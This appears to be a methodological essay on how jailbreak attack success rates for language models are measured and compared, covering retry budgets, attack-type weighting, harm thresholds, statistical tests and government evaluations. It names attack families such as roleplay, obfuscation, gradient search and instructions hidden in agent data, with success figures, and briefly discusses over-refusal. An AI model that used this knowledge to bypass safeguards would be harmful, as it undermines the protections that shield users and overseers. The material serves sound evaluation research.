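Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, which had ASRs of 0.89 and 0.31. The first attack left each request unaltered and varied the settings that control how random the system's responses are. It collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the most promising of these 392 responses for the judge. The second attack refined an addition to the request over 500 steps and then collected a single response. So 0.89 is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 is the share for which a single response succeeds.

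If each try of a prompt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *K* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>, and therefore

$$P(\text{success within } K \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The first attack could therefore have the higher ASR even if each of its responses was much less likely to succeed. Both ASRs may be accurate, but they estimate different quantities, so the comparison lacks conceptual coherence. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also count the second attack as successful if any of 392 versions from its 500 steps worked.

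They also measured how much an attacker gains from repeated tries alone. They sent the 160 prompts with the dating-app question to Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack, 50 times each, at the very high temperature of 2.0. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The team that wrote the prompts had reported a rate of 31% with one response each, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods, which also had about 50 tries. The judges differed, so 83% and 88% aren't exactly comparable, but most of the other methods scored below 60%. Some of the 83% must also come from harmless prompts.

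The same mismatch in the number of tries can reverse the order of two systems. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests once each to Llama 2 and Vicuna-7B, the success rate, as judged by Qwen3, was 0% for Llama 2 and 24% for Vicuna. With a hundred tries per request, Llama 2's rate was 50%. Comparing that 50% with Vicuna's 24% would make Llama 2 look more vulnerable, although it did better in the only test that used the same number of tries on both systems.

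### Rankings that change with the budget

Giving both systems the same attempt budget makes the comparison coherent, but the size of that budget can still change which system has the higher success rate. Suppose attacks on system A always succeed on 10% of prompts and never on the rest, while each try against system B has a 2% chance of success on any prompt. A's rate stays at 10% however many tries are allowed. B's rate starts at 2%, passes A's on the sixth try and reaches 87% after a hundred.

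Two operators can both be right about the probabilities and still choose different systems. An operator who suspends accounts after three harmful requests might reasonably prefer B. If people can download the model and leave a script running overnight, A is the better choice.

The reversal happens because the first few percentage points of *p* matter most when the attacker can retry. Raising a prompt's success probability from 0% to 2% adds 87 percentage points to the chance that it succeeds at least once in a hundred tries, while raising it from 50% to 52% adds practically nothing. So if two systems have the same average success rate on one try, the one whose probabilities vary less from prompt to prompt will have the higher rate on repeated tries.

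Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecast. They assume that success probabilities follow a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution across prompts, and derive the rate for a large number of tries:

$$\alpha_K \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,K^{-a}$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent *a* determines how fast the rate rises, and it is small when many prompts have almost no chance of success. Let system C have the distribution Beta(0.1, 0.9), so that about half of all prompts succeed less than once in a thousand tries, and let system D have Beta(1, 19), under which very few prompts are that hard:

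| Tries per prompt | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% | 41% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 10% | almost 100% | 53% | 98% |

C and D are less artificial than A and B, but their ranking also reverses as the number of tries increases. On a single try, the attack succeeds twice as often against C as against D. But to succeed on 80% of prompts, an attacker needs about 5 million tries per prompt against C and 76 against D.

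Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. A team can therefore use relatively few tries to estimate whether two systems' ranking is likely to reverse at a number of tries too large for it to run. The forecast assumes that tries are independent. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that near-copies of one prompt, independently varied prompts and attacks that adapt to earlier responses all produce different curves of success rate against number of tries.

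Most published reversals of this kind concern attacks on a single system. Feng and colleagues found that an attack that makes small random changes to the text had a lower ASR against GPT-4.1-mini than a rival attack after one try, but a higher ASR by 15 tries. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared the same type of random attack with one in which a second language model searches for a better prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, the search attack had an ASR of 60.5% after five calls to the target system, compared with 43.5% for the random attack. After a hundred calls, the random attack had the higher ASR, at 96.0% compared with 91.5%.

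Nguyen and colleagues report a larger reversal, on Vicuna. An attack that wraps the request in a fictional scenario had an ASR of 32% with one response per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had an ASR of 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When the researchers gave the fictional scenario five responses per request and cut the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds, the ASRs became 66% and 16%. With 50 requests, gaps of 32 and 50 points are too large for the choice of requests to explain, but the researchers didn't repeat the runs, so another search might have done much better or worse. Cutting five searches to one also removed four of the five starting points, so some of the lost successes may be due to that and not to the smaller number of responses.

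Researchers also disagree about the unit of the budget. He and colleagues count calls to the target system, because every attack on a closed system requires calls and providers limit and monitor them. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count the computation the attacker uses, by analogy with the "work factor" in cryptography, the effort needed to break a system. In their tests on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a search that uses the model's internal gradients took nearly 18 times as much computation as ready-made templates to succeed on half of the requests. He and colleagues object that nobody outside the provider can measure the computation inside a closed model. The better unit is whichever resource the attacker will run out of first, which is probably calls for someone using a monitored service and computation for someone with a downloaded copy.

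### Which attacks count, and for how much?

An ASR that covers several types of attack is a weighted average, and the weights are usually just the numbers of prompts that the team happened to write. Niloy and Rahaman wrote 50 prompts for each of five attack types, so each type has a weight of one fifth. These are the ASRs of two of their seven models, according to the content judge:

| Attack type | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma2-9B |
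|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 4% | 0% |
| Roleplay | 2% | 14% |
| Hypothetical framing | 82% | 56% |
| Instruction override | 6% | 4% |
| Obfuscation | 60% | 56% |
| **Equal weights** | **30.8%** | **26.0%** |
| **Roleplay counts for half** | **20.0%** | **21.5%** |

With equal weights, the Llama model looks more vulnerable. In the last row, roleplay has a weight of one half and the other four types share the rest equally, as might suit an app in which users chat with fictional characters. Now the Gemma model looks more vulnerable. The order changes when roleplay's weight passes 43%. (The reversal takes the table's rates as exact. In the data, the roleplay rates are one success and seven successes in 50, and Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.06.)

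More data would make the five rates more precise but wouldn't determine how to weight them. The weights have to come from a claim about the attacks the system will face, as specified by the goal distribution and the conditions of the threat model. Using equal weights also makes such a claim, which is seldom plausible.

Ehghaghi and colleagues provide a firmer example. They tested the model Qwen3-4B and a version of it with additional safety training on 200 HarmBench requests, with ten steps per attack and ten repetitions of each experiment:

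| Attack type | Original model | Safety-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search | 36% | 67% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 98% | 75% |
| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% |

The safety training apparently made the model much more resistant to rewriting and much less resistant to gradient-based search. The margins of error are 1 or 2 points, so chance explains neither change. The equal-weight averages, 73% for the original and 75% for the safety-trained version, hide both changes and would suggest that the training achieved nothing. An attacker needs the model's parameters to compute gradients, so for a company that offers the model only through a chat window, the other two attacks matter most. On those, the safety-trained version averages 79% and the original 92%. For a developer who publishes the parameters, gradient-based search, in the first row, matters too.

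### How harmful is a success?

The content judge in Niloy and Rahaman's study distinguished responses with usable harmful content from partial ones, which had heavy caveats or lacked important details. For the same 250 responses, Mistral-7B's ASR is 62.0% if partial responses count as successes and 8.8% if they don't. Of the 155 responses that the judge didn't classify as refusals or confusion, 133 were partial.

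A threshold that lowers every system's rate needn't preserve their order. Counting partial responses, Llama-3.2-3B has an ASR of 30.8% and Phi-4 20.0%. Counting only fully harmful ones, they have 1.2% and 2.8%. We can avoid the choice of threshold by giving each partial response a fraction *v* of the weight of a full one:

$$\text{Llama-3.2-3B: } 1.2+29.6\,v \qquad\qquad \text{Phi-4: } 2.8+17.2\,v$$

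Phi-4 has the higher score if *v* is below 0.13, and the Llama model has the higher score if *v* is above 0.13. So a reader who thinks eight partial answers do less harm than one complete answer would rank Phi-4 as more vulnerable. The models gave only three and seven fully harmful responses, which is too few to establish that ranking, but even if we knew the exact rates, we would still have to choose *v*.

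Alongside the ASR, He and colleagues report a graded score from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. This keeps more information than a yes-or-no verdict, but someone still has to decide how much each grade is worth. Nguyen and colleagues prefer to report compliance and severity separately, because readers can't see that decision in a single number. Severity also differs between goals. An ASR counts help with an insult and help with a weapon equally, so a system that refuses every request about weapons but writes insults freely may have a higher ASR than one that does the opposite.

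Some prompts do no harm when a system answers them. In their notes on the ten political prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues identified one clear violation, two clearly harmless prompts and seven borderline cases. Eight of the ten prompts begin with "can you" or "could you", so a system can answer by stating what it is able to do, without doing it. Llama 3 refused the clear violation and responded to the two harmless prompts only by asking for more information about the campaign. The borderline cases depend partly on whether general advice counts as "facilitating" political campaigning, which the provider's policy prohibited. The team that wrote the prompts had nevertheless treated ASRs above 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category as evidence that the systems were failing to enforce the policy.

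Counting answers to harmless prompts as successful attacks penalises a system for being helpful. Suppose that 20 of the 100 prompts in a test are harmless. System X answers all 20 and complies with 4 of the 80 harmful ones, so its ASR is 24%. System Y, which refuses anything that sounds sensitive, answers 2 harmless prompts and complies with 10 harmful ones, so its ASR is 12%. On the harmful prompts alone, X's rate is 5% and Y's is 12.5%. Stanford AIMS Lab warns against mistaking such over-refusal for robustness, and recommends adding prompts that everybody agrees are harmless so that needless refusals can be measured separately. The harmful prompts also need checking against a written policy before the test, preferably by someone who hasn't seen any system's responses.

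### The average attack and the strongest one

People who disagree about budgets and weights often have different ideas of vulnerability. On an average-case view, a system is vulnerable if the attacks it receives often succeed. On a worst-case view, it is vulnerable if a capable attacker can find one that does. If α<sub>*j*</sub>(*K*) is the success probability of attack type *j* within *K* tries, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is its weight, the two quantities are

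$$\text{average case: } \sum_j w_j\,\alpha_j(K) \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \max_j\,\alpha_j(K)$$

An attacker who can switch types from goal to goal will do at least as well as this worst case.

He and colleagues found a large difference between two systems in average ASR, but little difference under the strongest attack. They tested eleven attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, most of them with up to 100 calls per request. The average ASR was 38.5% for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 65.0% for GPT-4o, which had the higher rate for nine of the eleven attacks. The strongest attack succeeded on 97.0% of requests to gpt-oss-120b and 98.5% to GPT-4o, a difference of three requests. GPT-4o is clearly more vulnerable if attackers use whatever method they come across. Neither system offers much protection against someone who knows the strongest attack and can make 100 calls.

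Even the nine-to-two count depends on which attack is used. The random-change attack succeeded more often on gpt-oss-120b (71.0%) than on GPT-4o (54.5%), but an attack in which another model revises the prompt after each refusal succeeded less often on gpt-oss-120b (30.5%) than on GPT-4o (78.5%).

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports both the share of individual attempts that succeed against one model and the share of scenarios in which an automated search succeeds at least once. Individual attempts rarely succeeded in any domain. The search broke fewer than half of the scenarios for biological and chemical weapons, but it broke most of them in the other domains, which include cyberattacks and influence operations. A reader who saw only the first measure would think the model was well defended in every domain.

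The appropriate view depends on how harm accumulates. If each success does a little damage, as with insults or spam, the total depends on how often attacks succeed, so the operator should reduce the average. If a single success could be disastrous, the operator has more reason to ask whether a determined attacker would ever get one. *The Great Pretender*, by Monteuuis and colleagues, describes a third measure, which counts a goal as met only if all *K* tries succeed. That might suit an operator worried about criminals who build an automated service on the system and need it to comply every time. By this measure, system A stays at 10% because the same 10% of prompts always succeed, while system B falls from 2% for one try to 0.04% when two tries must both succeed.

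The worst-case rate also has a weakness, because most systems look alike after enough tries. If tries are independent, every prompt with any chance of success will eventually succeed. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that defenders should try to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, rather than aim for perfect resistance. They compare a model that complies at once with one that resists nine attempts and gives in on the tenth. Both have an ASR of 100% within ten attempts, although the second takes ten times as many attempts to break. In He and colleagues' test, the strongest attack needed an average of 7.1 calls per request against gpt-oss-120b and 3.8 against GPT-4o. Measuring effort can therefore distinguish systems that have the same worst-case rate.

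### Verdicts that survive every choice

Sometimes these choices don't affect which system ranks as more vulnerable. If one system has a higher success probability for every attack type and every budget of interest, it also has a higher weighted average, whatever the weights, and a higher worst case. Similarly, if its success probability is higher at every severity threshold, it is worse under any scoring that gives more weight to more harmful responses. In such cases, people can agree that the system is more vulnerable even if they define vulnerability differently.

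Mistral-7B comes close to this in Niloy and Rahaman's test. It had the highest ASR of the seven models for all five attack types, so weighting the attack types differently could not move it from last place. It also had the highest rate of fully harmful responses, at 8.8%, compared with at most 2.8% for any other model. The gap in ASR was smallest on obfuscation, where Mistral-7B had 72% and Llama-3-8B had 64%, a difference of four responses. But the test tried each prompt only once, and the table of systems A to D shows how a model with a low one-try rate could have a higher rate than Mistral-7B after repeated tries.

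Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks, with several attempts each, on an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, before any safety-relevant training and after each of three later training stages. Within ten steps, all three attacks succeeded on every request to the version without safety-relevant training. They succeeded on 31%, 42% and 50% of requests to the first-stage version, and on between 52% and 90% of requests to the two later versions. The first-stage version also took the most computation to break with each attack. It was therefore the least vulnerable to these three attacks by either measure, although developers normally release the final version. The order of the two later versions is less certain, because gradient-based search succeeded on 52% and 54% of requests to them, a difference within the margin of error.

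Because of the words "of interest", a claim that one system is more vulnerable than another can be true for one buyer and false for another. For example, safety-trained Qwen3-4B is less vulnerable than the original to both attacks that work through a chat window, but more vulnerable to the one that needs the model's parameters. When the order changes within the range that matters to a single buyer, we can still make a definite comparison by stating the condition, such as that system A is more vulnerable than system B to people who give up after five tries and less vulnerable to people who keep trying.

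## How do published comparisons handle the inference?

Few researchers who publish attack success rates (ASRs) test whether chance could explain the differences between them. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, examined 40 papers from 2022 to 2025 that use an ASR to evaluate jailbreaks. They found statistical methods in four (10%), but discounted two of these because one used statistics to study privacy leaks and the other to measure agreement between annotators. The remaining two (5%) report precision and recall, which measure how accurately a classifier labels things and can't show whether a gap between two systems exceeds chance. So none of the 40 papers appears to have tested such a gap.

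The 40 papers aren't a random sample of the field, since the only stated criteria for choosing them are topic and period. The result still fits the review of 445 benchmark articles mentioned earlier, in which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. A missing test isn't always a fault, because a difference as large as 96% versus 0% is clear without one.

### What the prompt experiment tested

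Machado and colleagues' own experiment produced a gap of exactly that size. They sent the 520 AdvBench requests to seven open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters. They switched three parts of the prompt on and off: a safety instruction telling the model to be cautious and harmless, an instruction about the form of the answer, and the attack. A judge model scored each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), and a score of 3 or more counted as a success. With an attack that encodes the request, the safety instruction had these effects on the six models for which results are available:

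| Model | ASR with the safety instruction | ASR without it | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 22.1% | 31.2% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 | 1.5% | 6.5% | 0.0001 |
| Zephyr-DPO | 11.7% | 10.4% | 0.95 |
| Zephyr-SFT | 96.2% | 92.9% | 0.005 |
| Mistral-Anthropic | 8.3% | 16.5% | 0.00007 |
| Mistral-CAI | 84.8% | 84.0% | 0.39 |

When the prompt included an instruction about the form of the answer, the attack succeeded on 96% of requests to Zephyr-SFT and 23% of requests to Llama 2. Without that instruction, it succeeded on fewer than 1% of requests to either model. The 73-point gap between the models therefore depended on one instruction in the prompt.

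The *p*-values come from the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The test assumes the groups are unrelated, but both contain responses to the same requests. It also compares the five-point scores, not the ASRs. Llama 2's ASRs correspond to 115 and 162 successes, and an unpaired test on those counts gives *p* ≈ 0.001 instead of 0.01.

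Machado and colleagues conclude that an ASR from a single prompt configuration is not enough to judge a model's safety, and their results support this well. They also draw conclusions about training methods by comparing models trained on example answers, on human feedback or directly on preferences between answers. The evidence for these conclusions is weaker because only two or three models represent each method. Each model is a cluster when comparing methods, so testing 520 requests per model doesn't make up for having so few models.

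### The largest of thirty differences

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested some of their differences for statistical significance. They audited six defences on six open-weight models, using 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. One defence, SmoothLLM, makes ten copies of each prompt with random character changes and takes a majority vote over the responses. On Microsoft's Phi-4, 24 of the 100 prompts succeeded without the defence and 38 with it. A chi-squared test, which is equivalent to the unpaired *z* test when comparing two rates, gives *p* ≈ 0.03. Pratap and colleagues call the increase "degradation caused by the defense".

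But this was the largest increase among 30 combinations of a model and a defence against single-message attacks. The more differences researchers examine, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. Without a defence, attacks succeeded against only two of the six models, so the ASR could either rise or fall in only ten combinations. If no defence had any effect and these ten results were independent, at least one would have *p* = 0.03 or lower roughly a quarter of the time.

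The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It works because the chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the chances for each test. For 30 tests the threshold is 0.05/30, or about 0.0017, and the Phi-4 result doesn't meet it. The result might meet it in a paired test, since the prompts were the same with and without the defence. To do so in the exact McNemar test, at least 22 of the 24 prompts that succeeded without SmoothLLM would also have to succeed with it.

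Pratap and colleagues highlighted one example of a higher ASR with a defence, but the audit contains stronger evidence that this can happen. DeepSeek-R1's ASR was 0% on 100 prompts without a defence and 11% with one called Erase-and-Check. If 11% means 11 of 100 prompts, Fisher's exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.0007, which meets the corrected threshold.

### Twenty-one pairs of models

Niloy and Rahaman compared seven models, using a Mann-Whitney test on each of the 21 pairs. They also calculated 95% intervals from the *t* distribution, which are nearly the same as Wald intervals with 250 prompts. For yes-or-no outcomes, the Mann-Whitney test is practically the unpaired *z* test, so it doesn't account for all seven models having received the same prompts. Fourteen of the 21 pairs differed significantly at the 5% level.

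If all seven models were equally vulnerable, we would expect about one of the 21 pairs (21 × 0.05) to be significant by chance. With separate prompts for each model, the probability of at least one false positive would be about 44%. Fourteen significant pairs are far more than chance would normally produce, so the models clearly aren't all equally vulnerable. But we can't tell from this count which of the 14 differences are real.

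The Bonferroni threshold for 21 tests is 0.05/21, or 0.0024. Recalculating the unpaired tests from the published rates shows that nine of the 14 pairs meet it. Six of the nine pair Mistral-7B with each of the other models. The other three are Llama-3.2-3B with Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B with Llama-3-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3-8B.

Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms but can detect more differences. The analyst sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with

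$$\frac{0.05}{m},\quad \frac{0.05}{m-1},\quad \frac{0.05}{m-2},\quad \ldots$$

stopping at the first that is too large. To see why this is safe, suppose that *k* of the pairs are really equal. When the analyst reaches the first of these, all *k* are still on the list, so the threshold is at most 0.05/*k*. The chance that any of the *k* falls below that threshold is at most *k* × 0.05/*k*, or 5%. In this case Holm's method also stops after nine pairs. The tenth *p*-value, for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, is about 0.0046, just above its threshold of 0.0042.

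Niloy and Rahaman state that they made no correction because their study was exploratory. This is reasonable as long as readers treat the 14 pairs as leads to follow up. A buyer who had already narrowed the choice to two models wouldn't need to correct for all 21 pairs. For example, Phi-4 and Llama-3.2-3B differ with *p* ≈ 0.006, which is good evidence if the buyer chose that pair beforehand but not if they picked it out of the results.

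A ranking combines all these comparisons, so it needs its own measure of uncertainty. We can get one from the nine differences that survive the correction. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models with significantly lower ASRs, and its worst is seven minus the number with significantly higher ones:

| Model | ASR | Observed rank (1 = lowest ASR) | Ranks compatible with the data |
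|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Phi-4 | 20.0% | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0% | 4 | 1 to 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 5 | 2 to 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% | 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 7 | 7 |

Only Mistral-7B has a definite place in the ranking. Paired tests would probably narrow the other models' ranges, but they wouldn't account for the effect of the judge. Switching to the faulty rule-based judge moves Llama-3.1-8B from the second-lowest attack success rate to the highest.

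In the same study, Niloy and Rahaman also base a positive claim on a non-significant result. The correlation between a model's size and the rank of its ASR was −0.64 (*p* = 0.12). They correctly report that this isn't significant, but they also list among their contributions that model size "does not predict adversarial robustness". With seven models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.79 or stronger to be significant at the 5% level, so the data are compatible with no relationship and with quite a strong one.

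### Declining to make an inference

Nguyen and colleagues avoid these problems by stating that they don't claim statistical significance. They did not repeat their complete experiment, and they advise treating differences from a single run as descriptive.

This is more cautious than necessary for some of their results. Averaged over the eight attacks, the ASRs according to the Qwen3 judge were 47% for Vicuna-7B, 23% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Llama 2. Each average covers 400 results, eight for each of 50 requests. Even if all eight attacks on a request always had the same outcome, leaving only 50 independent results per model, the gap between Vicuna and Llama 2 would be about 4.5 standard errors. Vicuna also had a higher ASR than Llama 2 for all eight attacks. Chance in the choice of requests can't plausibly explain this difference, although errors by the unvalidated judge might.

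The caution is essential for other results, such as those for the fictional-scenario attack, where the rates were 32% for Vicuna and 30% for Llama 2, a difference of one request. Nguyen and colleagues avoid overclaiming by labelling every difference as descriptive, but they leave readers to work out which differences could support a stronger conclusion. Readers can do this only because the paper gives the rate for each model and attack.

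### Government comparisons

Official evaluators often state their conclusions more strongly. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a September 2025 news release, describes DeepSeek's models as "far more susceptible" to jailbreaks than US models. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

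The release gives no sample sizes or intervals, but sampling error is not a serious concern with a gap of 86 points. Even with ten requests per system, nine successes against one system and one against the other would give *p* ≈ 0.001. The 8% seems to be an average, which could hide a more vulnerable US model. But CAISI evaluated four US models, so if each counted equally, none could have had a rate above 32%. R1-0528 was also the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so choosing it favoured DeepSeek.

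The figures can't show how far the result extends beyond one technique and overtly malicious requests, but "far more susceptible to jailbreaking attacks" is a claim about jailbreaks in general. The release also reports that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their data. In a later post about this type of attack, CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's models "remain more vulnerable" than leading US ones. A ratio of 12 to 1 is hard to interpret alone, because it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a buyer might respond to those differently.

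In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI measured resistance to hijacking by trying 31 public attacks on each model, with four malicious tasks and three ways of delivering the hidden instructions (emails, calendar events and documents). For each combination, it chose the attack that worked best on a development set, then measured that attack's ASR on a separate test set. This avoids the inflated ASR that comes from choosing and scoring an attack on the same cases.

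None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. The second part of the test was an automated search for new attacks tailored to each model. CAISI ran it five times per model and plotted the median and the middle half of the results, which shows how much the outcome varies. But the search covered only one malicious task and one delivery route, so it can't show whether the models would rank the same way on other tasks.

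The error bars on the ASRs for public attacks extend one standard error either way, which gives a confidence level of about 68%. Readers used to 95% intervals may assume that two rates differ significantly if their bars don't overlap. However, if two independent rates have equal standard errors, their bars separate when the gap exceeds 2 standard errors, but significance at the 5% level requires a gap of about 2.8.

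CAISI tested the US models with their developers' additional safeguards switched on, as the public receives them, and the open-weight models without such safeguards, as people would run them on their own servers. This is a fair comparison of complete systems, but it can't show which underlying model is more robust. Z.ai had published no security or safeguard results of its own to compare with CAISI's.

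CAISI's wording varies within the assessment. The phrase quoted earlier, "appears potentially more robust", comes from the summary and compares the model only with the Chinese open-weight models that CAISI evaluated. In the section on agent security, CAISI calls the model "probably more robust" to hijacking than other open-weight models, without that limit. The evidence supports the narrower wording, since the broader one is more confident and also covers models that CAISI didn't test.

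### Sampling error first, or validity first?

Researchers who want better comparisons disagree about where to start. Miller concentrates on sampling error and asks evaluators to report standard errors, cluster related questions, compare systems question by question and calculate statistical power beforehand. Bowyer and colleagues also want to account for sampling error, but with methods that work for small samples. Both largely accept the scores as valid measurements. Chouldechova and colleagues start with what the scores mean, arguing that many conclusions rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons or low-validity measurements". They ask researchers to define the threat model, check that both ASRs estimate comparable quantities and show that the judge and prompts measure them accurately.

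The two positions are compatible, and Chouldechova and colleagues use inferential statistics themselves. The practical question is which error to reduce first, and that depends on the size of the test. Suppose two systems have ASRs near 30% and the judge's errors shift the gap between them by 5 points. With *n* separate prompts per system, the typical total error in the gap is

$$\sqrt{0.05^2+\frac{2\times 0.3\times 0.7}{n}}$$

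Sampling contributes more error than the judge when *n* is below 168. With 50 prompts, the total error is about 10.4 points, and a perfect judge would reduce it only to 9.2. With 1,000 prompts, it is 5.4 points, and a perfect judge would reduce it to 2.0. Writing more prompts is therefore the better first step for a team with a small test, while checking the judge is better for a team with a large one. This calculation applies only if the two ASRs estimate comparable quantities. If one system gets a single try per goal and the other gets a hundred, the team needs to fix that first.

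Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers state what counts as a success and whether the attack success rate (ASR) counts responses or goals. Researchers should also record the number of responses, searches and calls to other models, and explain when an attack stops. They should test unaltered requests with the same number of responses as the attack, to separate the effect of the attack from that of extra tries. Where possible, the judge that scores the final responses should differ from the one that guided the attack. When researchers check a judge against human labels, matching the overall ASR isn't enough, because the judge and the people may have counted different responses as successes. Reports should also explain how the requests were chosen and how much the results vary when the complete experiment is repeated.

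NIST is preparing its own guidance. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first public draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft's practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. Its three sections cover defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Like Chouldechova and colleagues, the draft addresses what to measure before the statistics. It covers only automated benchmarks, which include fixed sets of attack prompts but not contests between human red teamers. CAISI expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation.

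### One result in three wordings

Pratap and colleagues' audit contains a simple comparison of two undefended models, IBM's Granite 4.1 and Phi-4. We can state the result in three ways, each of which requires more evidence than the one before:

| Claim | Wording | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | In this test, the judge counted 56 of 100 single-message jailbreak prompts as successful against Granite 4.1 and 24 against Phi-4. | The prompts, settings, judge and counts |
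| Inferential | Single-message jailbreaks like those in public circulation are more likely to succeed against Granite 4.1 than against Phi-4. | Also a case that the 100 prompts represent such jailbreaks, an interval that allows for related prompts, and the judge's error rates on each model |
| Evaluative | Granite 4.1 is more vulnerable than Phi-4. | Also a reason to think that success with single messages is what matters to the person relying on the claim |

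The inference is fairly well supported. The unpaired 95% interval for the gap between Granite's and Phi-4's attack success rates runs from 19 to 45 points, and it would still exclude zero if similarities between prompts made the variance six times as large. Three people checked some of the judge's labels, but the inference needs error rates for each model. For false positives alone to explain the gap, the judge would have to count about 42% of the failed attacks on Granite as successes and make no mistakes on Phi-4.

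Whether Granite is more vulnerable than Phi-4 depends on how people can attack the system. Pratap and colleagues also ran 1,000 conversations with each model in which the attacker spread a request over four messages while a monitor watched for harmful intent. These attacks succeeded 59.9% of the time against Granite and 56.1% against Phi-4. Even if all the conversations were independent, that difference would not be significant (*p* ≈ 0.09). An operator has good reason to call Granite more vulnerable if the system accepts only single messages, but little reason to prefer Phi-4 on this evidence if users can hold a conversation.
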